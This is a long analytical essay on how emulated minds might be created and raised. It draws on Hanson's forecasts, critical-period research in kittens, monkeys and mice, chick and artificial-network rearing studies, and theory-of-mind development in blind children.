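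Studies of ordinary people can't easily separate the effects of learning and aging, because someone who has learned for sixty years has also aged for sixty years. With emulations, researchers could run two copies of the same 30-year-old for a subjective century without simulating any cell damage, teach one copy a great deal and the other very little, and then have both study an unfamiliar subject. If the well-taught copy did worse, Hanson would probably be right that learning itself makes minds less flexible. Until someone can do this, the estimate of "a few centuries" is a guess.

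A loss of flexibility also matters only if the world changes. At a thousand times human speed, a subjective century takes about 37 days. Hanson expects the emulations' economy to double roughly every month, so an emulation running at that speed would see about one doubling in its whole career. He therefore thinks typical workers would rarely need retraining, while slower ones would see their jobs change during their careers. A fast emulation could be quite inflexible and still do its job well.

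### Where young minds would come from

Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain and to come from people at the height of their careers. Later scans would come from young people, who learn better. Only a few would need to grow up, because employers could then copy them as adults. If a million workers descend from one child, an 18-year childhood averages about nine and a half minutes per worker. An employer could afford an extremely good upbringing because its cost would be divided among so many workers.

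Training might not be kind to young emulations. Hanson expects employers to want consistent workers but very varied trainees, since they would copy only the best. If 100 trainees have normally distributed ability, the best will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so a training method that doubles the spread also doubles the best trainee's lead over the mean. The employer can ignore how badly the method turns out for the other 99. Young emulations could also watch older copies of themselves doing the same jobs, which would help them plan but might make it harder to form aims of their own.

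In a July 2016 post on the blog Bayesian Investor, McCluskey asked how young emulations would come to exist, since Hanson's book had little about children. McCluskey thought they would adapt better to the emulated world than people scanned as adults, and listed seven possible ways to create them. Three avoid scanning a living child. Emulations might simulate an embryo's growth, which McCluskey guessed would be two to five times harder than ordinary emulation because of the extra cell types. Small errors in cell division would also add up. Companies might scan aborted late-term fetuses, since research on them is less regulated than research on children. Or they might scan children whose bodies were frozen after death. Alcor, which freezes people in the hope of reviving them, seemed to have only one patient under 21, so one family's decision could affect which personalities became common.

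The remaining routes depend on someone getting around the law. Rich parents might upload themselves and want to take their children with them. Corporations might pay a small country to allow scanning, though McCluskey doubted that the minimum age would go much below 16 at first. People might travel to the emulations' cities to be scanned, or companies might scan children in places where nobody enforces the law. McCluskey gave most routes a roughly 50% chance, and scanning in lawless places somewhat less.

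If the six likelier routes were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be 1 − 0.5<sup>6</sup>, or about 98%. But they are far from independent, because a strict international ban would block several of them and a failure to simulate development would make all of them fail. McCluskey's conclusion that there is a "fairly high probability" that young emulations will exist is about as strong as those odds justify. The guess about embryos also looks optimistic, because an embryo has to build the whole brain.

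In *How Culturally Plastic?*, Hanson answered the legal objection by arguing that the emulated economy would need only a small number of human scans, perhaps dozens of them from children, and that some people would volunteer. If young minds were hugely more productive, the few places that allowed such scans would soon dominate the rest, and other places, foreseeing this, would give in. Only global coordination could prevent it. Hanson also argued that farming and industry had overcome whatever older values stood in their way. He agreed that growing a mind from conception would avoid a fight with human opponents, but he had left it out of the book because it would require a substantial new technology.

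The disagreement is mostly about human law, and the emulations' speed supports both sides' arguments. The emulations' culture would have thousands of subjective years to change, but human legislators would have only a year or two, and McCluskey expects them to do very little in that time. Hanson concedes that how far humans would adapt is an open question.

The speed of Hanson's competition depends on how much young minds are worth. Suppose two countries start with equal economies. One scans children and doubles its economy every month, while the other refuses and takes 5% longer to double. After a year, the first economy would be only about 1.5 times the size of the second, which is too small a lead to dominate it. If the country that refused took twice as long to double, the first economy would be 64 times as large. So a ban on scanning children would probably survive if the advantage were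 small, but would come under great pressure if it were very large.

The advantage might well be small. Hanson expects emulations to save copies of themselves at least every five subjective minutes, so an employer could restart a promising 20-year-old from the archive whenever the older copies became too inflexible. Scanning younger children would be worth the trouble only if growing up in the emulated world taught them something a 20-year-old can no longer learn. That depends on how firmly early experience shapes the brain, which rearing experiments have tested directly.

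### A forecast from theories of adult development

Some psychologists think that adults, like children, develop in stages. Lawrence Kohlberg sorted moral reasoning into levels, from avoiding punishment to following shared rules to judging those rules by principles. Robert Kegan described how people learn to step back from their needs and loyalties and examine them. Michael Commons ranks tasks by how many layers of simpler actions a person has to coordinate. An essayist on the forum LessWrong treated all three as measures of "phenomenological complexity", a concept Worley (2017) also discusses in *Phenomenological Complexity Classes*. The essayist applied these measures to Hanson's world.

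The essayist expects complex reasoning to be more common among emulations than among people today, because most emulations would be middle-aged or older. They would have more self-control, understand one another better and coordinate more easily. Their law would rely less on written rules and more on the judgement of respected individuals. Their sense of personal identity might become so weak that their society would resemble an insect colony. The essayist calls the later predictions more speculative and says they rest largely on personal observation.

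The essayist is probably right that a population of experienced 60-year-olds would handle many social situations better than one of 25-year-olds. But the essayist first argues that a larger share of emulations would reach the later stages, and then writes as if most of them would. If 10% of people reason at the highest stage at 30 and 20% do so at 60, making everyone 60 would double the share but still leave 80% below that stage. By the essayist's own account, most people in industrial societies struggle to get past the first of the three broad stages.

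The essayist also points out that successful people in complex organisations are usually middle-aged and often reason in complex ways. That may be because organisations promote people who already reason this way. In Hanson's world employers would choose whom to copy, so selection could produce a society of sophisticated thinkers whatever their age. Selection could also favour simpler thinkers, who the essayist suggests might be happier in repetitive jobs.

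The stage theories are not firm enough to support predictions about centuries of further growth. The essayist supposes that Hanson left out developmental psychology because it lacks a strong consensus. Kohlberg assessed people by how they justified their answers to moral dilemmas, but someone can reason elaborately about a dilemma and still treat colleagues badly. Bonnitta Roy, a guest on Rutt's podcast, objects that stage theory describes a pipeline more than real development. These doubts leave little reason to expect a further stage at 150 that nobody has reached at 80, though they don't show that adults stop maturing.

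More years might also bring too little variety for the forecast to hold. The essayist suggests that complexity may grow with the variety of a person's experience, which in human lives includes raising children, changing jobs, falling ill and losing parents. An emulation might spend a century in one virtual office with the same team. Hanson thinks such teams would often be created, socialise and retire together. The emulation could become superb at its work but learn little about anyone outside the team.

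Copying is more likely than age to weaken an emulation's sense of identity. Hanson expects emulations to fear the end of one copy much less than people fear death, because other copies carry on. If so, a 20-year-old emulation could hold this attitude as strongly as a 200-year-old, and a child raised among copies might find it ordinary.

### Childhood at a thousand times human speed

The arithmetic of speed is the most dependable part of these forecasts, since it doesn't rely on psychology.

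| Speed | An 18-year childhood takes | An hour alone lasts | A one-second pause lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 18 years | 1 hour | 1 second |
| 10 times | 1.8 years | 10 hours | 10 seconds |
| 100 times | 66 days | about 4 days | 1 minute 40 seconds |
| 1,000 times | 6.6 days | about 42 days | nearly 17 minutes |

At Hanson's typical speed, a human carer who slept for eight hours would leave the child alone for 11 months. A toddler who fell over and cried would wait nearly 17 minutes for even an "are you all right?" to begin, and much longer for it to finish. Even a devoted human could not raise a child this way. Carers working in shifts could prevent the long absences, but not the pauses in every conversation.

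Running a childhood faster doesn't save any computing either. If the computing needed per day is proportional to speed, a childhood run a thousand times faster uses a thousand times as much per day for a thousandth of the days. The employer gets a trained adult sooner, but has less chance to correct mistakes. At that speed, a problem noticed after twelve hours would already have lasted 500 subjective days.

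Human carers could raise an emulated child if it ran at about human speed whenever they were together. Operators could pause the child when nobody was available, so that it never experienced the absence, and run its sleep at a thousand times normal speed. If the child slept a third of the time, eighteen subjective years would take about twelve calendar years. This is feasible but would take nearly as much of the carers' time as an ordinary childhood.

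An emulated child who ran at a thousand times human speed all day would need carers who ran as fast. These could be artificial characters, though Hanson thought intelligent ones would usually be too expensive. Language models have made conversation cheap, but a program that took two seconds to answer would keep this child waiting for what felt like 33 minutes. It would have to reply within about a millisecond to seem prompt, and nobody knows whether a child could learn to trust and understand people from artificial characters.

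Emulated adults are the more plausible carers, because they could run at the child's speed and would remember being children. They would have to be close to the child. Hanson calculates that emulations at this speed can meet comfortably in virtual reality only within about 15 kilometres of each other, because a signal at the speed of light takes a tenth of a subjective second to travel that far and back. Between London and New York, the round trip would take at least 37 subjective seconds.

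They would also have to want to raise children. In Hanson's scenario, employers choose workaholics, and he thinks that changes to emulated minds might reduce the inclination to be a parent. A thousand excellent engineers and managers may include few people who are good with a two-year-old. Anyone who planned to raise children at this speed would therefore need to scan some willing and capable parents first, and keep them running for the whole childhood.

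## Rearing experiments with animals, cultured neurons and artificial networks

Rearing experiments can show which effects of early experience last and which an animal can make up for later. The classic ones used kittens and monkeys, and newer ones also use chicks, neurons in a dish and artificial networks.

### Kittens with one eye closed

In the early 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel sewed one eye of newborn kittens shut for several months. *Against cortical reorganisation* recounts that when they reopened the eye, the kittens could barely see with it and were very clumsy. The main change was in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes* reports that in this early work only one of 84 neurons responded to the eye that had been shut.

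*Sensitive and critical periods in visual sensory deprivation* (Voss, 2013) reports that the effect of closing a cat's eye depended on the cat's age. Kittens became vulnerable early in their fourth week, stayed highly vulnerable for about three weeks, and then became less so until the end of the third month. Within that time, closing an eye for three or four days caused a lasting loss. In adult cats, even very long closures had little or no effect.

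Hubel and Wiesel also closed both eyes from birth, and more than half of the neurons still responded to both. If the loss came from disuse alone, closing both eyes should have been at least as harmful as closing one. When the researchers covered the eyes alternately, so that they never worked together, nearly every neuron ended up responding to only one of them. They concluded that the eyes compete for neurons and that an eye with no input loses neurons to the other.

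An emulation scanned in infancy would face the same competition between the eyes, so two equally poor virtual eyes might do this circuit less harm than one good eye and one faulty one. At a thousand times human speed, three or four subjective days pass in four to six minutes, so a fault in one eye's video feed could do lasting damage before an operator had time to respond. The exact figures would differ for humans, whose vulnerable period is longer than that of kittens.

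### Moving and being carried

In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether kittens could learn to use their sight without moving themselves around. They raised ten pairs in the dark, except for three hours a day in a striped drum. One kitten of each pair walked around in a harness, while bars and gears carried the other through the same movements in a basket. Both saw much the same things, but only the walking kitten controlled what it saw.

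After about 30 hours in the drum, the walking kittens stretched out their paws when a surface came near, blinked at approaching objects and avoided the deep side of a glass-covered drop. The carried kittens did none of these things until they had spent two days moving freely in a lit room. They had missed some learning but could catch up, whereas the kittens with one closed eye had lost connections permanently. The carried kittens may also have paid less attention, since nothing they did made any difference.

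So an operator could not raise an emulated infant on recordings of another child's life. The infant would see everything that child saw, but would probably not learn to guide its own hands until it had a body to control.

Some of this learning happens during sleep. Blumberg and Adolph, in *Protracted development of motor cortex constrains rich interpretations of infant cognition*, describe eight-day-old rats that twitch their limbs and whiskers hundreds of thousands of times a day while asleep. The brainstem, at the base of the brain, produces the twitches. Each twitch sends sensation back to the brain, including the motor cortex, which helps control movement in adults. At this age the motor cortex senses the limbs but doesn't yet move them, so it is active only after a movement. The body map it forms this way lines up with the map it later uses to control movement. The recordings suggest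 that the later map builds on the earlier one, but they don't prove that the later map would fail to form without twitches.

The motor cortex takes over control of movement slowly. In kittens less than 60 days old, electrically stimulating it causes movement at only 5% of the sites tested, compared with about 67% by 81 to 90 days. Blumberg and Adolph date the first signs of this control to about day 25 in rats and between three and six months in humans. Babies who have a stroke around birth usually show no disability until they are at least six months old, whereas the same damage paralyses an adult at once.

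An early scan would need a working brainstem, because a newborn's cortex cannot move the body by itself. It would also need its body during sleep. Operators who ran the child's nights at high speed might be tempted to switch the body off to save computing, which would remove the sleep twitches. Operators could also learn little about what a newborn emulation understood by watching it move, since its cortex would not yet be producing the movements.

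### How a critical period opens and closes

Most of what researchers know about the mechanism comes from the visual cortex of mice, rats and cats. Before the eyes open, chemical signals and spontaneous activity in the retina lay out a rough map of the visual field. Soon after the eyes open, the neurons respond to light, mainly in the eye on the opposite side of the head.

In the standard account, the critical period opens when inhibition reaches a certain level. This happens as fast-firing neurons called parvalbumin cells mature and begin to inhibit their neighbours by releasing a chemical called GABA. *Glial regulation of critical period plasticity* cites as evidence that benzodiazepines, drugs that strengthen the effect of GABA, can start the period early, and that deleting a gene cells need to make GABA can delay it permanently.

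When one eye is closed during the period, the parvalbumin cells quickly lose much of their input, so they inhibit their neighbours less. For a short time the neighbours fire more easily and can be rewired, and they weaken their connections from the closed eye and strengthen those from the open one.

Several brakes then end the critical period. Perineuronal nets, meshes of protein and sugar, form around the parvalbumin cells and make their connections harder to change. *Regulating Critical Period Plasticity* also lists two receptors, Nogo and PirB, that limit rewiring, and a protein called Lynx1 that affects the balance between excitation and inhibition. The synapses that bring signals into the cortex from the thalamus, a relay station for the senses, lose much of their plasticity. Synapses within the cortex keep more of theirs, so an adult can keep learning without having to learn to see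 again.

Gorzek and Trachtenberg (2025), in *A Critical Look at Critical Periods*, accept that critical periods close but doubt that they have a distinct opening. Researchers inferred an opening because closing one eye in the first week after the eyes open did not change the balance between responses to the two eyes. Gorzek and Trachtenberg think this measure misses the damage. If the closed eye is on the opposite side of the head from the recorded neurons, responses to it develop fairly normally that week, while responses to the open eye fail to strengthen as they should. The balance therefore looks the same as in any immature brain. Recordings also show that excitation and inhibition are already balanced when the eyes open, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that plasticity has to wait for inhibition to catch up with excitation.

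Crude vision in an emulated newborn's first days would do little harm if the standard account is right. But if Gorzek and Trachtenberg are right, the cortex learns from the first image it receives, so the builders should have good vision ready before they start the emulation.

Raising cats, rats and mice in the dark makes the critical period for vision start later and last longer, according to *Enhancement of visual cortex plasticity by dark exposure*. But after a long time without light, their visual neurons respond less and lose the selectivity they had at birth. Operators who wanted to postpone an emulated infant's visual development would therefore have to pause the whole emulation, because its vision would slowly get worse if it kept running without visual input.

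Researchers have also reopened these periods in adults. *From Resilience to Vulnerability* describes experiments that used an enzyme to dissolve the nets in adult rats. After this treatment in the visual cortex, closing one eye makes neurons respond more to the other, as it does in young rats. An adult rat that learns that a sound no longer brings a shock often becomes afraid of it again later, whereas in an infant the fear seems to disappear for good. Dissolving the nets in the amygdala, a region involved in fear, makes adults unlearn fear as infants do.

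Other researchers transplanted immature inhibitory cells into the visual cortex of adult mice. A new critical period began about 34 days later, when the cells had reached the age at which a mouse's own inhibitory cells are thought to open the first one. Gorzek and Trachtenberg suggest a different explanation, in which the new cells easily lose their input when an eye closes, as young cells do, and this lets neighbouring cells rewire.

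### Setting the timing in software

An operator could change a few numbers to do what these researchers did with enzymes and transplants. An adult scan might want an infant's plasticity back for a month to learn a language, because people who never hear certain speech sounds in infancy lose some of the ability to tell them apart. A child whose virtual eyes had been faulty might need a longer critical period. *Shifting Developmental Trajectories During Critical Periods of Brain Formation* describes similar aims in medicine, where researchers hope to treat brain disorders by reopening critical periods in adults or by ending periods of abnormal plasticity early.

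More plasticity is not always better. *Closing the Critical Period Is Required for the Maturation of Binocular Integration* reports that an extended critical period with normal vision helped mice with a weak eye catch up. But mice without the Nogo receptor, whose critical period continued into adulthood, could fail to develop normal depth perception. To judge depth, a neuron has to respond to the same feature through both eyes. Gorzek and Trachtenberg describe how the cortex keeps forming such neurons and discarding the badly matched ones until the critical period closes. If it stays open, the cortex may never settle on a well-matched set.

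Changing one number could also have unintended effects. Mice given a benzodiazepine to start the critical period early did not develop some of the neurons that normally combine input from both eyes. Inhibition affects almost everything the cortex does, so a setting meant to help a child learn to speak might also change how the child sees or how long the child's fears last. Reopening a critical period also brings back the old vulnerability, so an adult who does it to learn a language could lose the use of an eye because of a faulty video feed.

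Builders might even reopen a critical period by accident. A connectome does not include perineuronal nets, because they are neither neurons nor synapses. If builders copied an adult brain with realistic rules for plasticity but without brakes such as these nets, parts of the cortex might become as changeable as an infant's, and the emulation could slowly lose abilities that the donor had kept for decades. If they copied a young brain without the brakes, its critical periods might never end.

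### Growing up alone

In the 1960s the psychologist Harry Harlow and colleagues raised rhesus monkeys from birth in closed steel chambers, where they saw no other monkeys. Monkeys isolated for three months were in shock when they came out, but most soon learned to play with others. Those isolated for six months huddled, rocked and hardly played, and those isolated for twelve months showed almost no social behaviour. Six months of isolation did much less harm when it began at six months of age.

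The isolated monkeys could later solve laboratory puzzles about as well as other monkeys, so the damage was mostly social. An emulated child raised alone might also do well on every reasoning test, and its operators would discover the problem only when it met somebody. The lack of company may not have done all the harm, because the bare steel chambers also gave the monkeys little to look at or do.

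Harlow's group at first thought the damage was permanent, since monkeys of the same age attacked the isolated ones or ignored them. In 1972 Stephen Suomi and Harlow tried younger companions, putting four males that had been isolated for six months with normal three-month-old females. The females clung to the males instead of fighting them, and later started to play. After about six months, the males behaved almost like normal monkeys. In 1975 Melinda Novak and Harlow had similar success with monkeys that had been isolated for a year.

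Voss calls a period critical only if the brain fails to develop normally without the right experience at the right time, and sensitive if experience has an unusually strong effect. By these definitions, the period for social development in these monkeys looks sensitive, although four animals are a small sample. The result also suggests a treatment for an isolated emulation. If the operators had saved early copies of a child who grew up normally, they could start one as a younger companion, provided they were willing to raise that child as well.

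Timing also mattered in mice. Makinodan and colleagues (2012) isolated mice for two weeks right after weaning, from day 21 to day 35. As adults, the mice were less sociable and had poorer working memory, and living with others again did not repair this. The nerve fibres in their prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, had thinner insulation, which slows signals. Mice isolated after day 35 did not show these effects. A brain model that left out the insulating cells, which are not neurons, would not capture this kind of damage.

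Early hardship also seems to affect the mechanisms behind critical periods. *Early life adversity shapes neural circuit function during sensitive postnatal developmental periods* reports that early adversity leaves animals with fewer parvalbumin cells and denser perineuronal nets around those that remain. *Early life shifts in cortical inhibitory–excitatory balance underlies sensitive periods* reports that stress, nutrition and drugs can all change when such periods open and close. So the way an emulated child is treated could affect how long it is able to learn, even if the operators never change any settings.

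### Chicks and networks in the same chamber

Justin Wood's group at Indiana University raises newborn chicks and artificial networks in matching surroundings. Chicks suit this work because they can walk on their first day. In one experiment, 35 chicks hatched in the dark and then lived alone in white boxes with a screen at each end. For the first week, the only object each chick saw was a virtual one that turned back and forth through 60 degrees. Chicks imprint on, or become attached to, the first thing they see. In the second week, the researchers therefore showed this object on one screen and a new one on the other, and measured where the chick spent its time. The chicks recognised their object from 11 viewpoints they had never seen.

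In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the boxes in a video game engine. They recorded what a virtual agent saw as it moved around and trained networks on these images alone. The first five types of network recognised the object between 68.5% and 82.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A smaller version of the best one reached 88.9%.

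Some of the networks learned only from the timing of the images. They treated images that came within about 300 milliseconds of each other as views of the same scene and learned to represent them similarly. One very small network of this kind scored 52.5% before training and 77.2% after it. Nearly all the networks trained this way also did well or poorly on the same viewpoints as the chicks.

These scores make the networks look more like chicks than they are. To get them, the researchers trained a separate program to sort the networks' output, using correct answers that no chick ever received. Most of the time-based networks also passed a second test without such help. But the networks did not decide where to go or what to look at, and a network can contain the information it needs to tell two objects apart without being able to act on it. In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant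 object recognition* (2023), Wood's group let networks control the bodies of artificial chicks. The artificial chicks developed something like imprinting but were far worse than real chicks at recognising the object.

Pandey and colleagues also trained networks on video from cameras that people wore in everyday life. These networks did about as well on the test as networks trained only on images of a white box with one object in it. An emulated infant may therefore not need a very detailed world for basic object recognition, as long as it can see things from many angles.

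The appearance of the world matters, however. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks recognised objects with surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects. In earlier experiments, the same group found that chicks learn badly from objects that move too fast or jerkily. An emulated infant running at a thousand times human speed would need a thousand times as many images per second to see smooth movement, so a virtual nursery that showed too few could damage its vision.

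Chicks also know some things they did not learn from their upbringing. *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024) describes two experiments with eight chicks each. Chicks in the first never saw one object pass behind another, while chicks in the second saw thousands of objects vanish behind a screen and reappear in the wrong place. Both groups still searched as if hidden objects stay where they are. A grown emulation would have to develop this expectation before its virtual birth, and an operator might not be able to train it away afterwards.

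Researchers disagree about how much young animals inherit. Justin Wood argues in the International Congress of Infant Studies' *Solving the origins of knowledge* (2025) that networks with no built-in knowledge can develop the core skills of newborns by learning to predict what they sense, before and after birth. Queen Mary University of London's *Unsupervised strategies for naive animals* (2026) describes a model by Elisabetta Versace and Benjamin de Bivort, who think that inexperienced animals start with weak, short-lived evolved preferences. Because these preferences are weak, they can point an animal in a useful direction without committing it to a mistake.

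These views may be closer than they sound. Samantha Wood (2026), of the same Indiana group, said in a lecture that the skills come from general-purpose networks combined with "structured, domain-optimized bodies". If part of an animal's evolved knowledge is in its body, an emulation with a crude body would lack it, even if its brain were perfect.

### Company for artificial fish

The group has tried the same approach with social behaviour. McGraw, Lee and Wood (2024), in *Parallel development of social behavior in biological and artificial fish*, started from a study of young zebrafish, which swim closer together as they grow. That study described the change with one rule. If a fish has N<sub>1</sub> others on one side and N<sub>2</sub> on the other, the probability that it turns towards the first side is

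P = p × N<sub>1</sub> / (N<sub>1</sub> + N<sub>2</sub>) + (1 − p) / 2

Here p is the share of time the fish spends responding to others. It rises from 0.01 at six days old to 0.47 at 24 days and 0.54 in adults. An adult with three fish on its left and none on its right turns left 77% of the time. At six days old, it would do so 50.5% of the time.

McGraw and colleagues put 20 artificial fish in a virtual tank. Each fish had its own network, which received small images from a camera on the fish's head and chose how to move. The networks got a reward only for seeing things they could not yet predict, a simple form of curiosity, and none for staying near other fish. During training the fish began to swim together, and p reached or passed the adult value. McGraw and colleagues think this happened because other fish were the least predictable things in the tank.

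The researchers then raised orange and blue artificial fish in separate groups. Real zebrafish spend about 62% of their time near fish of the colour they grew up with, and most of the artificial fish spent almost all their time near fish of that colour. Artificial fish raised alone showed little or no preference, as did most of those whose curiosity the researchers had cut to a thousandth.

Before these tests, McGraw and colleagues stopped the networks from learning, to imitate the end of a critical period. They list this as one of the conditions for curiosity to produce social behaviour. It probably matters a great deal, and the fish's loyalty to their group may amount to curiosity in networks that stopped learning at the right time. If the fish had gone on learning, familiar companions would have become predictable and strangers more interesting.

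The experiment shows that curiosity and learning can be enough to make a simple animal seek company, though McGraw and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show real fish learn this way. Following others is also very different from trusting them or understanding what they want. If an emulated infant's interest in people did start like this, its surroundings could easily misdirect it. For example, the infant might be more curious about wallpaper that flickers at random than about carers who follow a script.

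### Neurons that learned a game

*In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* (Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that connected living neurons to a simulated world, the video game *Pong*, in which a paddle has to hit a ball. The researchers grew the neurons from mouse embryos and from human stem cells on chips covered with electrodes. Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position by which of them pulsed and how fast. Activity in other regions of the culture moved the paddle up or down.

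If the paddle hit the ball, all the electrodes gave the same short burst. If it missed, the neurons received four seconds of random pulses, and the ball started again in a random direction. The design came from a theory that living systems act to make their input more predictable, so the neurons would act to avoid the random pulses.

Kagan and colleagues compared the first five minutes of each session with the next fifteen. Both the mouse and human cultures hit the ball more times in a row in the later period. Three controls did not improve: chips without cells, cultures that received no information about the ball, and a program that moved the paddle at random. The human cultures started worse than the chips without cells but ended better than all the controls.

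A second experiment varied the feedback. All the cultures could sense the ball, but only those that received predictable pulses after a hit and random ones after a miss improved during a session. Cultures that got a few seconds of silence after a miss did not improve significantly, though they still played better than cultures for which the ball just bounced back. Like the carried kittens, the neurons needed to affect what they sensed in order to learn. However, the cultures did not get significantly better over three days of testing, so there is little sign that they built on what they had learned the day before, as a developing brain must.

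The word "sentience" in the title caused a dispute. Thirty researchers signed *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023). *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (Kagan, Razi and colleagues, 2023) was the experimenters' reply to complaints that they had used unsupported terms, oversold the work and left out earlier research. They conceded that some citations were missing but defended their definition of sentience, which requires only that a system respond to sensory impressions through internal processes that adapt. A thermostat that adapts to a household's habits might meet this definition. Kagan had already told Scientific American that the neurons were far from a real brain and showed no signs of consciousness.

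A blog post on The NESS (2022) offers a simpler explanation, in which neurons happened to fire in the right direction and the predictable pulses reinforced that pattern. Tara Spires-Jones, quoted by the Science Media Centre (2022), likewise called the results "simple (albeit interesting and scientifically important) circuit responses". Both readings are consistent with the cultures changing with feedback. The random pulses may just have broken up the patterns that preceded misses, so that the patterns behind hits lasted longer. For emulations, the experiment suggests that even a small piece of brain tissue can adapt to a simulated world if its actions have consequences there, but it is very weak evidence that such a piece would have a mind.

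### Why the results may not carry over to people

The mechanisms of critical periods in animals probably apply to humans better than their timing does. Blumberg and Adolph cite a model that accurately predicts the timing of 271 events in brain and body development across 18 mammals. The events come in much the same order in every species, but the gaps between them vary. The motor cortex takes 3.6 to 7.3 times as long to begin controlling movement in humans as in rats. In mice, the period for competition between the eyes closes by day 35 to 40, according to *Comparative Neuroplasticity in Frontal‐ and Lateral‐Eyed Mammals With Induced‐Binocular Vision Dysfunction*. Multiplying by the same factors would put its end in humans at four to ten months, but children remain at risk of losing sight in a deprived eye for several years. A builder who scaled up a mouse's timetable could end an emulated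 child's visual development before its first birthday.

Some abilities have no good animal model. Experiments with monkeys can show how isolation affects play and aggression, but chicks and kittens do not learn a language or work out that someone else holds a false belief.

The problem of the digital sphinx arises again with artificial networks, because very different designs can pass the same test. Four kinds of curiosity each made artificial fish swim together, and both of the main types of vision network learned to recognise the chicks' object. McGraw and colleagues compared only behaviour, not neural activity, and most of Pandey and colleagues' networks learned by a method that brains are unlikely to use.

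Networks may also have much less to learn than an animal does. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026), an artificial fly with goals of its own picks one of seven actions, such as turning left or grooming, every tenth of a second. The steps and grooming movements come from recordings of real flies, so this fly, like Eon's, never has to learn to walk.

A harder test is whether a model develops the same impairments as the animal under the same conditions. An emulated kitten should lose the use of an eye closed during its fifth week, keep the use of an eye closed in adulthood, and become vulnerable again when its simulated perineuronal nets are dissolved. An emulation that passed all three tests would probably have the right mechanism for that one circuit. Researchers would still need to test the circuits for hearing, fear and social behavior separately, because each develops on its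 own timetable.

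## Children who grew up without sight, language or steady care

Researchers investigate what children need in order to work out what someone else believes by studying people whose childhoods lacked one thing but not others. Most children born blind have a family and a language. Deaf children whose parents don't sign can see faces and usually have devoted parents, but may go for years without a language they can fully perceive. Children in the worst orphanages could see and hear, but no adult stayed with them for long.

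### Blind adults and other people's beliefs

Before they can talk, sighted babies learn about people largely by watching them. They see where someone looks, what she reaches for and how her face changes when she gets it. If theory of mind depended on this information, people blind from birth would reason about beliefs differently.

Pascual-Leone, Bedny and Saxe (2009), in *Growing up blind does not change the neural bases of Theory*, tested this by scanning the brains of blind and sighted adults as they listened to stories. Some stories were about what a person believed, and others were about photographs, which can also show something that is no longer true. A second experiment compared beliefs based on seeing or hearing with bodily sensations such as hunger. In both groups, the same brain regions responded most to beliefs, including the temporoparietal junction, which lies above and behind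 the ear.

Equally strong responses in a brain region can hide a difference, because separate groups of neurons within it may do different work. Koster-Hale, Bedny and Saxe (2014), in *Thinking about seeing*, therefore looked at the detailed pattern of activity. They reanalysed scans of 13 sighted and ten blind adults, leaving out one blind volunteer who had been able to see until the age of two or three. The stories came in matched versions about seeing or hearing. For example, a character might recognise a person by handwriting in one version and by footsteps in the other. In both sighted and blind adults, stories about seeing produced a different pattern in the right temporoparietal junction from stories about hearing.

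The blind adults' scans bear on a dispute about how people understand minds. Some philosophers and psychologists think we imagine ourselves in the other person's place and reuse our own experiences, in which case somebody who has never seen should have only a patchy idea of what seeing is. Others think children build up a theory of how minds work, partly from what people tell them. A blind child who hears "I see your toy on the top shelf" can work out that other people detect things from a distance. The scans fit the second view better. An emulation without a sense of smell could probably understand that its carer had smelled smoke, as long as people talked to it about smells.

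But these volunteers were about 50 years old on average, with decades to make up for a slow start, so we can learn little from the scans about how hard it was for them to catch up.

### How far blind children fall behind

Richardson, Saxe and Bedny (2023), in *Neural correlates of theory of mind reasoning in congenitally blind children*, scanned 17 blind and 114 sighted children aged 4 to 17. They also gave a spoken test of theory of mind to 12 of the blind children and 21 of the sighted ones. The blind children answered 70% correctly and the sighted children 80%, a gap that was no longer statistically significant when the researchers included a few sighted children from outside the age range. The two groups did not differ reliably on questions about false beliefs or about what a character could see.

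In the scanner, the blind children's brains responded more weakly than the sighted children's and did not respond most to stories about minds, as is usual. Inattention may explain some of this. When the researchers checked whether the children were following the stories about minds, blind children answered correctly 75% of the time and sighted children 88%.

Richardson and colleagues also describe an earlier comparison of 45 blind and 37 sighted children. In one task, a child heard a familiar song with an unexpected ending and had to say what an absent friend would expect to hear. Sighted children passed tests like this reliably at 5.1 years and blind children at 6.7. Some older studies reported delays lasting into adolescence, but Richardson and colleagues think the researchers often failed to screen out other disabilities or used objects that blind children rarely handle.

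*Theory of Mind Development in Children With Congenital Visual Impairment* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found a delay in theory of mind even though it excluded children whose blindness came from brain injury or premature birth. The study used first-order questions, about what someone believes, and second-order questions, about what one person thinks another believes.

| Children aged 7 to 10 | Number | First-order score (out of 4) | Second-order score (out of 4) | Vocabulary score |
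|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sighted | 60 | 4.00 | 3.97 | 51 |
| Legally blind, some sight | 33 | 3.85 | 3.09 | 34 |
| Totally blind | 23 | 3.17 | 2.30 | 34 |

The blind children had much smaller vocabularies than the sighted children, which makes the two groups hard to compare. Totally blind children and those with some sight are easier to compare because their vocabularies were about equal. The children with some sight did better on first-order questions, so sight itself seems to help a little. Totally blind children with good vocabularies did about as well as sighted children, but nearly every sighted child got full marks, so the test could not have shown whether sighted children were further ahead. By age 11, all the blind children got full marks too.

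Yang and colleagues then gave a harder test to 166 visually impaired people aged 7 to 19, who had to notice when a character in a story said something tactless. Vocabulary predicted their scores best, followed by age. How much sight they had made no detectable difference once the researchers controlled for vocabulary and age.

Some studies, including *Pragmatic Abilities in Children with Congenital Visual Impairment*, find no delay, but Yang and colleagues point out that 21 of the 24 visually impaired children in that study had some sight. *Exploring Theory of Mind Use in Blind Adults During Natural Communication* cites evidence that the delay affects mainly children whose blindness has a neural cause. Yang and colleagues' exclusions suggest that this is not the whole explanation. Most likely, totally blind children are delayed by a year or two, some of them longer, and most catch up by talking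 to people.

*Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting* describes blind infants who sometimes freeze and fall silent when somebody touches or speaks to them. Their parents often have to put into words the feelings and intentions that a sighted baby could read from a face. An emulated child with poor vision would need carers who did the same.

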